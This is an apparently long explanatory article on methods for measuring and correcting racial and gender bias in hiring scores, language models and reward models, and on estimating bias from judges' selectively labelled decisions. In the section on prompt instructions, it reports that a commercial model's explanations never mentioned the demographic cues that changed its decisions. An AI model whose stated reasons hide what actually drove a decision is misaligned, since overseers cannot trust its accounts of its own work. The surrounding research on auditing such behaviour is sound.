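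Adjusting a yes-or-no input requires a random draw. In the hiring example, 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants hold the certificate, and the adjusted rate must be 50% in both groups. The method randomly picks one in six white certificate holders to treat as having no certificate, and one in six Black applicants without a certificate to treat as having one. A model fitted to the adjusted data gives 49 + 8 × adjusted certificate. Both groups average 53, but two white applicants who both hold the certificate can score 8 points apart by chance.

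This method also needs every applicant's race at the time of scoring. A linear version can avoid that by keeping only combinations of inputs that are uncorrelated with race. With two inputs there is just one such combination, the certificate plus a third of the neighbourhood, and the fitted score is

46.8 + 9.3 × certificate + 3.1 × neighbourhood

The model gives applicants a bonus for living in neighbourhood 1, which the evaluators never did, because this offsets the certificate gap on average. The bonus goes to White applicants who live there but not to Black applicants who live elsewhere.

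Equalising the averages makes sense if the groups are equal on average. Johndrow and Lum assume this for reoffending, because police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct and nobody knows by how much. They also assume that rearrest is a fair measure among people of the same race. On records from Broward County, Florida, their method produced nearly identical predictions across races with only a slight loss of accuracy. However, they measured accuracy against rearrest, the label they consider biased.

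Assuming equal averages may be reasonable in the version of the hiring example where 60% of each group can do the job. It is wrong in the original example if the certificate measures qualification.

Lindholm and colleagues object to requiring that insurance prices be independent of a protected trait. They construct a case in which expected claims depend on one permitted factor and not on the trait, so a price equal to that factor involves no proxy discrimination. But the factor has a correlation of 0.1 with the trait among one insurer's customers, so the price fails the independence test. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could use the factor freely. The first insurer's price also fails two other common fairness tests, one that compares prices among people with the same claims and one that compares claims among people with the same price.

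Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the insurer with the correlation would have to charge everyone the same. Strictly, it could also restore independence by subtracting a ninth of a second factor that is unrelated to expected claims but strongly correlated with the trait. That would work like the bonus for neighbourhood 1 and be about as hard to defend to a customer.

### When fewer inputs predict quality better

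Restricting the model to legitimate factors looks like a sacrifice of accuracy. With biased labels it can be the opposite, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Suppose a developer adds an input to a model that predicts a biased label. Measured as mean squared error, the change in the model's error on true quality is

(error on the label that the new input removes) − 2 × (average covariance of the new prediction with true quality, among people who have the same values on the old inputs)

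A positive result means the model has become worse at predicting quality. The term for the label is never negative, so the new input improves the model only if it also tracks true quality closely enough.

In the hiring example, adding neighbourhood to the model that uses the certificate reduces the error on the recorded ratings by 1.35. Unbiased ratings do not vary among applicants with the same certificate status, so the covariance is zero and the error on unbiased ratings rises by the same 1.35. The table compares the models so far, using 48 + 10 × certificate as the unbiased rating so that a shift shared by all applicants does not count as an error.

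| Model | Score | Racial gap | Error on recorded ratings | Error on unbiased ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and neighbourhood, race left out | 48.9 + 10.5 × certificate − 2.3 × neighbourhood | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Certificate only, race left out | 47.6 + 10.8 × certificate | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Race averaged out | 48 + 10 × certificate | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Inputs uncorrelated with race | 46.8 + 9.3 × certificate + 3.1 × neighbourhood | 0 | 10.7 | 2.7 |

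Among the first three models, the ranking on recorded ratings is the exact reverse of the ranking on unbiased ones.

An input can also push a model's scores in the wrong direction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model a city where people behave the same in every neighbourhood but police make more arrests in some of them. Among people with the same number of past arrests, those in heavily policed neighbourhoods have offended less on average, because heavier policing accounts for more of their arrests. They are still more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict future arrests therefore gives them higher scores, even though they are expected to offend less. Leaving neighbourhood out makes the model better at predicting behaviour.

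The case for dropping inputs depends on label bias. If the label differs from true quality only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, extra inputs never make the predictions worse, given enough data. A developer who cannot observe true quality has to judge from knowledge of the decision which inputs are likely to track the bias.

### Redaction and rubrics on real applications

Isley and colleagues tested these corrections on the 1,112 applications to a master's programme described earlier, after adding a known gender bias to the scores. The results therefore apply to race only by analogy. The researchers used language models to embed the résumés, transcripts, letters and essays, kept 250 numbers for each type of document, and added some structured data. They then used ridge regression to predict the biased scores and simulated admitting the top fifth of applicants.

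To measure the audit gap, they made a male and a female version of each application. A language model marked the applicant's name and every pronoun, title, family role and single-sex organisation that revealed the applicant's gender, and supplied male, female and neutral alternatives. A second model looked for anything the first had missed. The replacement names belonged to earlier applicants from the same country, because home countries are prominent in the applications.

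The formula that links label bias to the model's bias is

audit gap = audit gap of a model trained on true scores + (evaluators' average bias for men − their average bias for women) × (average change in the estimated probability of being a man between the two versions)

It assumes that the evaluators' bias depends on gender and nothing else in the application. If b is the number of points added to men's scores and taken from women's, the bias differs by 2b between men and women. The estimated probability of being a man changed by 0.91 between versions, so 91% of the added bias reached the model. With an open-source embedding model, the probability changed by 0.67.

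Isley and colleagues redacted the applications by using the neutral alternatives. This guarantees an audit gap of zero, because the male and female versions become the same document. Redaction leaves the rest of the text intact, so it loses little other information but also leaves subtler patterns in place. It lowered the AUC for recovering gender only from 99.6% to 81.3%, so a model trained on biased scores can still learn to penalise women.

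With a rubric, the developer lists the legitimate factors and gives the model only those, rather than deleting suspicious information. Isley and colleagues started from the programme's scoring guide, watched admissions officers at work, and asked what was missing when the model and the officers disagreed. Their final rubric had 396 items, of which 335 came from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. The items included grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. A language model then filled in the rubric for each applicant.

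Gender was much harder to recover from the rubric, with an AUC of 61.7%. The rubric model's audit gap stayed close to zero however much bias the researchers added. The rubric also produced the most gender-balanced classes of any method, and the classes with the highest original scores. Orthogonalised embeddings left a moderate audit gap and selected a weaker class. Because these embeddings are independent of gender, a model that uses them must admit men and women in proportion to their applications, even if one group is better qualified.

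A model given both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than a model given only the rubric, but it predicted the original scores less accurately. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem predicts this pattern when the added inputs carry bias and little additional information about quality.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the same officers and scoring guide that shaped it also produced the "true" scores. Isley and colleagues partly address this by using a different measure of quality, the first-year quantitative grades of students who enrolled in 2024. They added a gender bias to the grades and trained new models. The rubric models again chose students with better actual grades, and the gender balance changed less as the bias grew. On other measures, such as previous grades and admissions test scores, the rubric did well but was not always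 the best.

Isley and colleagues also ran one check on race, using domestic applicants and adding a bias in favour of white applicants. A model could predict from the embeddings whether an applicant was white, with an AUC of 91.9%. The models trained on embeddings reproduced the bias, while the racial composition of the classes the rubric models selected changed much less. The researchers did not make white and nonwhite versions of the applications, so they could not measure an audit gap for race.

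Rubric scores depend on who or what assigns them. When the researchers had the language model score the male and female versions separately, most items barely changed, but some shifted detectably. They did not repeat the scoring with another language model. Items such as clarity of writing could plausibly penalise a dialect, so a developer concerned with race should run the same comparison on racial cues. A recommender's endorsement may also reflect prejudice, and including it in the rubric treats it as a legitimate factor.

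### Why averaging penalised women

With text, race or gender is no longer a column that a developer can set to its average. Adding such a column does not help much when the text already identifies the group, because the regression then has hardly any comparable men and women. Isley and colleagues averaged over the rewritten applications instead:

corrected score = w × h(male version) + (1 − w) × h(female version)

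Here h is the original model and w is a fixed weight. If the rewriting is consistent, this also guarantees an audit gap of zero, but only for the cues it changes. In the earlier case, half of the Black applicants and none of the white ones have a distinctive name. If the developer averages the model's predictions over distinctive and ordinary names equally, living in neighbourhood 1 still lowers the prediction by 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the racial gap is 2.7 points instead of 2.0.

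Averaging generally did better than redaction and orthogonalisation in the admissions experiment, but the resulting class had substantially fewer women and was much less academically prepared than the class admitted using the rubric.

The reason is that the embedding model already favoured women before anyone added bias. Trained on the original scores, it gave the female version of an application 0.64 points more than the male version, with a margin of error of 0.56. The officers do not seem to have favoured women. After adjusting for the rubric items, men's scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models with a broader set of inputs, including past grades that the embeddings captured poorly, showed practically no gap.

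Isley and colleagues therefore suspect that the embeddings missed some strengths that were more common among women, and that the model used gender as a proxy for them. Averaging removed the effect of gender as if it were favouritism, which left women with lower scores than they had earned.

The same thing can happen with race. Suppose unbiased evaluators give 10 points for a certificate, which 80% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants hold. Black applicants average 58 points and white applicants 54. The developer has no record of who holds a certificate, so a regression of scores on race and neighbourhood assigns the whole difference to race. Averaging out race then gives everyone 56, which takes 2 points from the average Black applicant even though the evaluators were unbiased.

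A biased model can therefore look fair. By the formula for the audit gap, the embedding model's 0.64 points in favour of women would exactly cancel if the evaluators favoured men by 0.7 points, and an audit would find no gap.

Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Amazon's hiring tool, which penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The penalty alone does not show that Amazon trained the tool on biased hiring decisions, which is the usual explanation. The tool could have learned the same penalty from unbiased decisions if it lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender.

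### Biased weights inside a rubric

Restricting the inputs controls which factors a model can use but not how much weight each one gets. In the hiring example, the certificate-only model gives the certificate 10.8 points instead of 10. This small distortion favours white applicants because they hold the certificate more often. If the rates were reversed, the weight would fall to 9.2, and the model would undervalue a qualification that Black applicants were more likely to have.

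Isley and colleagues give public service as an example. If women do more of it and evaluators mark women down, a model may learn to undervalue public service.

They tested the problem by adding points for applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and deducting points from everyone else. The rubric model's audit gap stayed near zero, and it still selected more women than the embedding model. But majors were among the rubric items, so the model learned to reward the favoured ones. As the bias grew, the original scores of the class it selected fell, eventually below those of the class the embedding model selected. An audit that swaps names and pronouns would not have detected the problem.

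Averaging out race corrects part of this. In the hiring example, it restores the certificate's weight of 10 because the evaluators penalise race itself. It would not undo a bonus for certain majors, because the regression would attribute that bonus to the majors whether or not it included gender. Someone has to look at the weights and ask whether the programme would defend them. This is possible with named items but practically impossible with a thousand numbers from an embedding.

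### Correcting individual decisions

Employers could also leave the model unchanged and correct only the decisions that race changed. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) scores each person twice, once as they are and once with race, sex and age set to the values of the advantaged group, and flags the decision if the two scores lead to different outcomes. Unflagged decisions are the same under both scores, so reversing every flagged decision gives the same results as using the second score for everyone. This amounts to averaging over groups with all the weight on the advantaged one.

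Barach's paper is about hiring but uses data from other settings. Barach trained one model to predict which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, and counted a high predicted income as being hired. A second model used the COMPAS records on criminal defendants, with a low-risk rating as the favourable outcome. The impact ratio below is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the advantaged group's.

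| Data and group | Impact ratio before | After correcting flagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| Census, sex | 0.078 | 0.449 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.645 | 0.703 |

All three ratios stay below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features the audit treated as merit, such as education and weekly hours, because they correlate with group membership.

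A correction can work and still leave a racial disparity in outcomes. In the hiring example, scoring applicants as 50 + 10 × certificate removes all of the evaluators' bias, but an employer who hires every certificate holder still has an impact ratio of 0.67. The remaining disparity may reflect a legitimate difference, a proxy wrongly labelled as merit, or both, and the ratio alone can't show which.

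The improvement in the census data is also less encouraging than it looks, because most of the corrections would reject people who had been successful. The audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions, of which 7.1 percentage points were successes that would become rejections and 0.9 were rejections that would become successes. Correcting every flagged decision would therefore reduce the share of successful people from 12.8% to about 6.6%. An employer with a fixed number of places would then have to lower the pass mark, which would change the ratios again.

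Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer rather than reversing them automatically. In the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest difference between the two scores would find 55% of the people the model had wrongly rejected in this sense. Reviewing the same number of people chosen by group membership would find 6%.

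## Correcting language models and reward models

A language model infers race from a name, a college or a dialect, rather than from a separate input that a developer could average out. The effect of race on its output is also not confined to a single weight. Isley and colleagues averaged scores over rewritten applications, but this does not help with a chatbot, because its output is text rather than a score.

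That leaves four places to intervene: the instructions in the prompt, the model's internal activations, further training, and the preference data used to train a reward model.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model to ignore race. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried this on two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 jobs, giving each a few qualifications and an Asian, Black, Latino or white name. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points. LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than white applicants, a gap of more than 25 points.

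Their bias score compares the decisions for the same profile under the four kinds of name. It is 0 if all four decisions agree and 50 if the model always accepts two and rejects two. The table shows how three instructions affected Gemma.

| Added instruction | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: change in acceptance rate (points) | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: change in acceptance rate (points) |
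|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 | 20.3 | −20 |
| Do not discriminate, because it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 | 20.6 | −36 |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0 | −55 | 0 | −64 |

Gemma rejected everyone, so the zeros in the last row are not a success. Most of the instructions made LLaMA accept nearly everyone.

Larger models follow such instructions better, but the improvement may not hold with a realistic prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with altered names and one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points. When they added a company's name and location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small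 24B selected Black candidates for interviews 11 points more often than white candidates. The gap was 6 to 9 points in the same direction for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before deciding, but it came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity-related phrases in Meta's description caused the gap, but deleting them made little difference. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, by contrast, found that the wording of job advertisements mattered, and recommends auditing it. An employer therefore has to test the exact prompt it will use.

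Reading the model's explanations cannot replace this test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cues changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

These results are now out of date as a description of leading models. Gao and colleagues found gaps of at most 1.6 points in models released in 2026. But their prompt included only the candidate's profile and the firm, job title, location and date, with no description of the company's culture. The smaller gaps could therefore come from the plainer prompt as well as from better models.

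### Removing race from a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. If applications with white and Black names produce systematically different activations, a developer with access to the model's internals can find the difference and remove it. Customers who can use a commercial model only through an online service can't do this unless the provider makes the edit.

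Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps, which they repeated for every layer:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios with white and Black versions, and average the activations for each version. Call the averages m(white) and m(Black).
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction: t = ½ [m(white)·u + m(Black)·u].
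4. When the model reads a new résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − t)u.

After the last step, every applicant has the same position along the race direction, and anything at right angles to that direction is unchanged. Setting that position to zero instead of the midpoint also worked for two of the models, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The hiring example shows why the texts in step 1 should differ only in race. Suppose a language model has learned the evaluators' rule, and its activations are two numbers, one for the certificate (1 or 0) and one for being Black (1 or 0). If the developer uses pairs of applications that differ only in the name, u involves only the second number. The edit sets that number to 0.5 for everyone, so the score becomes 48 + 10 × certificate, which is also the result of averaging out race.

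If the developer uses the real applicants instead, the averages are (0.6, 0) for white applicants and (0.4, 1) for Black applicants, so the race direction includes part of the certificate. After the edit, both groups average 53 points, and a Black applicant scores 1.8 points more than a white applicant with the same certificate status. The developer meant to remove the direct effect of race but equalised the group averages instead.

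In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. Where a model had been unbiased to begin with, its acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost in general ability, measured by a multiple-choice knowledge test called MMLU, varied by model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
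| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also worked on a cue that redaction would probably miss. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either that of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or that of Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap even though the race direction was derived from other texts. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) gives a reason for caution about indirect cues. When models guessed a person's race, editing the neurons linked to indirect mentions left some bias in place and corrected the errors less well than editing those linked to explicit racial terms.

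Gao and colleagues did not test any correction, so their audit does not show whether the edit would work as well on 2026 models.

### Race subspaces

A single direction may not capture everything a model encodes about race, so Nguyen and Tan used a method called distributed alignment search to look for a subspace, a set of many directions. In Gemma, the subspace had 500 dimensions, out of 2,048 in each activation.

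The search starts with two applicants, a target and a source, who have different names and qualifications. The researchers first record what the model decides about the target's qualifications under the source's name. They then run the target's original profile, but overwrite part of its activation:

new activation = (target's activation outside the subspace) + (source's activation inside the subspace)

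If the subspace encodes race as the model infers it from names, this should change the decision the same way changing the name would. Training adjusts the subspace to make the two decisions agree as often as possible. For Gemma, they agreed in up to 85% of test cases for admissions and 84% for hiring.

To correct the model, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's activation inside the subspace with the average across applicants of all races.

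| Gemma | Bias score | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, before | 13.5 | 62.0% | 49.8% |
| Admissions, after | 5.8 | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Hiring, before | 8.6 | 69.5% | 62.0% |
| Hiring, after | 5.3 | 66.0% | 67.5% |

The bias score fell by about 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The score does not show which group is favoured, and in admissions a 12-point gap in favour of white applicants became a 5-point gap in favour of Black applicants. Deleting the subspace entirely reduced the admissions score by 81% but made Gemma reject every job applicant. With LLaMA, averaging reduced the admissions score by 32%, but neither method worked for hiring.

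The subspace carried over to only some new tasks. Editing the subspace found in the admissions task reduced Gemma's bias score in hiring by 63%. But when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profiles stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias little more than averaging the whole activation did, so the reduction may have had nothing to do with the race subspace. In LLaMA, the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

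Karvonen and Marks had more success moving from invented scenarios to real résumés. They used larger models and a different method. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

A model may also encode race without acting on it. The preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports no racial gap when Gemma-3 12B judged 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The average difference in activations within a pair still grew from layer to layer, and adding a multiple of it to the middle layers could reverse nearly all the decisions. The reversals went mostly in one direction, and in another model, Qwen2.5, they went mostly in the opposite direction. But the researchers added 5 to 40 times the average difference that a name makes, so the experiment is weak evidence that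 names affect ordinary applications. It does show that mortgage decisions can respond to this information, which is a reason to repeat the audit after any change to the model.

### When a model overlooks race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model seems to discriminate because it fails to detect race. Erasing race, by contrast, assumes that a model discriminates because it detects race.

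Researchers compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one before and one after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In explicit questions, they asked each version how far it agreed with a stereotype, such as that "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit questions, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver".

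| | Unbiased model | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

To find out why, Sun and colleagues studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied activations for "black" and "white" from its aligned and unaligned versions into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned version's activations shifted the answer towards colour, while the unaligned version's gave both meanings about equal weight. The researchers suggest that alignment training restrains the model's answers when it detects that the topic is race, and that a word puzzle does not trigger this restraint.

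They therefore strengthened the model's representation of race in two ways. First, they overwrote the activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", which lowered the share of stereotyped pairings in the 8B model from 97% to 71%. Separately, they trained the model further on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms, which lowered the share to 42%. Explicit bias also fell.

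Training only the earlier layers worked as well as training all of them and did less damage. On a separate bias test, the model failed to give a clear answer to 0.7% of the questions originally, 3.7% after training only the earlier layers, and 17% after training every layer.

The two remedies conflict because they assume different causes. If information about race shifts a decision in one direction, erasing that information removes the shift. If the association affects decisions even when the model does not recognise race, erasing race leaves the association in place and may remove the restraint the model shows when it does recognise race.

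Résumé screening looks more like the first case. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the share of stereotyped pairings in the aligned 70B model was only 38.5%, presumably because the names made race obvious. Karvonen and Marks found gaps that already favoured Black candidates, so greater awareness of race could widen them. In Nguyen and Tan's experiment, stating each applicant's race reversed Gemma's bias in admissions, and the model accepted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants.

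Making a language model aware of dialect may worsen its bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the dialect of a tweet increased bias against African American English in every model tested, whereas Sap and colleagues found the opposite effect in human annotators.

### Correcting the preference data

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes as the preferences. They then gave the model two copies of the same answer, one starting with "I am black." and the other with "I am white.", and it chose the "black" version 79% of the time. When the better of two different answers began with "I am white." and the worse one with "I am black.", the model's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. The test is artificial,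 since the model also chose an answer with either statement over the same answer without one more than 90% of the time. They report that adding altered examples to the training data reduced the bias.

The Bradley-Terry model shows how such examples can work. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, one in mainstream English and one in African American English, and choose mainstream English 73 times. The fitted difference in score is

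ln(73/27) = 1.0 point

The developer now copies every pair, swaps the dialects of the two answers, and leaves the annotator's choice attached to the same content. In the copies, mainstream English wins 27 times. Across all 200 pairs, each dialect wins 100 times, so the difference is ln(100/100) = 0. The annotators' bias remains in the data as random error about which content was better, which matters less as the number of pairs grows.

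Dialect has to be exchanged in both directions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a one-sided version of this method on reward models that overvalued stylistic faults such as jargon and vagueness. It added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the fault written in, which substantially reduced the overvaluation. Applying the same one-sided method to dialect would train a reward model to penalize it.

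Adding a fixed bonus for the dialect would not work either, because a bonus that corrected one task could add bias to another. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that the direction of reward models' dialect bias changed with the task. When scoring words one at a time, the models even gave words found only in the dialect higher scores than words found only in standard English.

### Correcting the reward model

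Developers can also leave the data alone and change how the reward model learns from it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = error in predicting annotators' choices + λ × (gap between groups beyond the allowed limit)

Training raises λ for as long as the gap exceeds the limit. The gap is the difference between groups in the average probability that the model gives to the annotators' preferred answer. Developers can also restrict the comparison to people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. Choi and colleagues call this version counterfactual fairness, but it compares averages over different prompts and doesn't test whether changing the race in a single prompt changes the score. A reward model could therefore satisfy it and still have an audit gap.

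In a test on US census data about employment, the penalty reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. The test was an ordinary prediction task and did not involve a chatbot.

A corrected reward model is useful only if the correction reaches the chatbot trained on it. Choi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it does. They prove that fairness carries over from the reward model to the chatbot when training also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, and they report less demographic bias and fewer harmful answers across several language models. The proof covers only the kinds of fairness built into the penalty, so a developer who cares about the audit gap still has to measure it on the finished chatbot.

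### Correcting the chatbot during training

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how an uncorrected reward model passes on bias. They gave a widely available reward model identical answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white. On average, the model scored the answers 0.24 points higher when the person was white.

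This gap alone would not affect the chatbot. In the training method they used, the chatbot learns by comparing the scores of several answers to the same prompt, and adding 0.24 to every score leaves the comparison unchanged. The harm comes from a smaller bonus for tailoring an answer to the race in the prompt, which training reinforces. Answers the chatbot had written for the white prompt scored 0.33 points higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt, while answers written for the Black prompt scored only 0.15 points higher under the white prompt. The bonus is half the difference between these two figures, or 0.09 points.

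To measure the consequences, Demir and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained only on conversations that mentioned no people. Ordinary training with the reward model made its answers more helpful, but it also increased the racial and gender gaps in yes-or-no decisions and made the advice and tone of longer answers less consistent between groups.

Four corrections were tested, all of which left the reward model unchanged. Forcing the chatbot to use similar wording for both prompts worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on longer answers. Averaging each answer's score under the two prompts can favor an answer whose scores differ widely. For example, an answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both.

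The most successful method compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt. For a prompt about a white person, the gap is

average score of the answers written for the white prompt − average score of the answers written for the Black prompt, after swapping "Black" and "white"

Training penalises the squares of this gap and the matching gap under the Black prompt. AI judges rated the resulting answers the most consistent, and the chatbot stayed about as helpful as with ordinary training. The four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none brought it back to its level before training with the reward model.

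Demir and colleagues also had to decide when race or gender should matter. Of their 2,582 pairs of prompts, they labelled 1,737 as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different ones, for example because a health risk differs. They accepted either approach for the other 466. These labels serve the same purpose as an employer's list of legitimate factors and are just as open to dispute. The word swap also does not cover names or dialect, so the method as tested does not correct bias from those cues.

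### Generating text from corrected data

A language model can also introduce racial gaps when it invents people, for instance to produce test data. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) correct this without access to the model's internals. They fit a statistical model to survey data, use a causal graph to remove the effects the user objects to, and draw a person's education, income and other details from the result. The language model then writes a story around those details.

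The user can keep some paths, such as the one through the certificate in the hiring example, and remove others. Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on racial gaps in drug use and diabetes and on gaps between men and women in employment and pay. When they removed all the effects, none of the 20 remaining gaps differed significantly from zero.

The method needs representative population data and a credible causal graph. It applies to invented people, whose details the developer can choose. A real applicant's details are fixed, so an employer would have to correct the score instead. If the employer calculates that score outside the language model, it would again be using the methods for recorded features, and the language model would only write up the result.

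## Estimating bias when some outcomes were never observed

Most of the corrections so far don't use a record of people's outcomes. A developer who wants equally qualified people to get equal scores needs one, but because of selective labels it usually covers only the people whom an earlier decision let through. Training on such a record can even reverse the evaluators' bias, as the example of the certificate holders showed.

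D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that a model would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see which was right, but it had no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

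The best-studied case is bail. An American judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Researchers count a missed court date or a new arrest during release as misconduct, but they cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Comparing detained and released people with the same criminal record doesn't solve this problem, because the judge may have noticed something at the hearing that isn't in the data.

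### Judges of differing leniency

Many courts assign judges in rotation, so chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge. Where this is true, all judges see the same mix of defendants on average. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and the lenient judges' records show how those defendants behave after release.

Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 20%, 23% and 26% of those released commit misconduct. What share of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone?

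| Judge releases | Misconduct among those released | Lowest possible rate for all defendants | Highest possible rate for all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 14.0% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 23% | 18.4% | 38.4% |
| 90% | 26% | 23.4% | 33.4% |

If the judges have equal caseloads, about 23% of all the people they release misbehave. This is too low an answer, since the misconduct rate rises with leniency. Each extra 10 points of release adds 3 points of misconduct, so the three judges lie on a straight line:

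misconduct among those released = −1% + 0.3 × release rate

At a release rate of 100%, the line gives 29%. This is extrapolation, because no judge in the data releases everyone.

The last two columns use no line. The most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 26% of those misbehave, which is 23.4% of all defendants. The other 10% stayed in jail. If none of them would have misbehaved, the overall rate is 23.4%, and if all of them would have, it is 33.4%. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general rule:

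lowest possible rate = the largest value, over all judges, of (share released who misbehaved)

highest possible rate = the smallest value, over all judges, of (share released who misbehaved + share detained)

Here, the most lenient judge's cases determine both limits of the range. Every value between those limits is provably compatible with the data, so narrowing the range requires a further assumption.

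The assumed line alone narrows the 10-point range to a single figure of 29%. For the line to be right, 56% of the people whom the most lenient judge detained would have to misbehave if released, since 23.4 + 0.1 × 56 = 29. If 80% of them would misbehave, the overall rate would be 31.4%, but the three judges' records would be the same.

Random assignment alone therefore does not settle the answer. Chen and colleagues also derive a formula that gives an exact rate without a line:

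rate for all defendants = Cov(released and misbehaved, judge) / Cov(released, judge)

The formula assumes that the hidden facts that make some defendants riskier are unrelated to how much the choice of judge affects their release. In the example, the share of defendants who are released and misbehave rises from 14.0% to 23.4% as the release rate rises from 70% to 90%. The formula gives 9.4/20 = 47%, which is above the highest possible rate, so the assumption must be false here. The formula treats defendants on whom judges disagree as typical of all defendants, but they are riskier than most.

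Even when the requirement holds, training models for the worst case within the possible range may work better than using the exact formula. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 approved home loans, hid some of the repayment records to imitate ten loan officers of differing leniency, and trained models to predict repayment. The models trained for the worst case were more accurate, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate.

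### Measuring bias in the judges' decisions

To measure racial bias, a researcher estimates the misconduct rate separately for each race. Suppose a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and the researcher, extrapolating across all judges, estimates misconduct rates of 30% and 40%, respectively.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 63 | 48 |
| Released, misconduct | 18 | 20 |
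| Detained | 19 | 32 |
| Estimated number who would misbehave if released | 30 | 40 |

The judge released 81 of 100 white defendants and 68 of 100 Black defendants, a gap of 13 percentage points. Among defendants who would behave well, the judge released 63 of 70 white defendants (90%) and 48 of 60 Black defendants (80%). Among those who would misbehave, the judge released 18 of 30 white defendants (60%) and 20 of 40 Black defendants (50%). Both comparisons show a gap of 10 points between people who would behave the same way, and the other 3 points reflect the difference in risk. This calculation requires knowing how many of the detained defendants in each group would have misbehaved, but not which ones.

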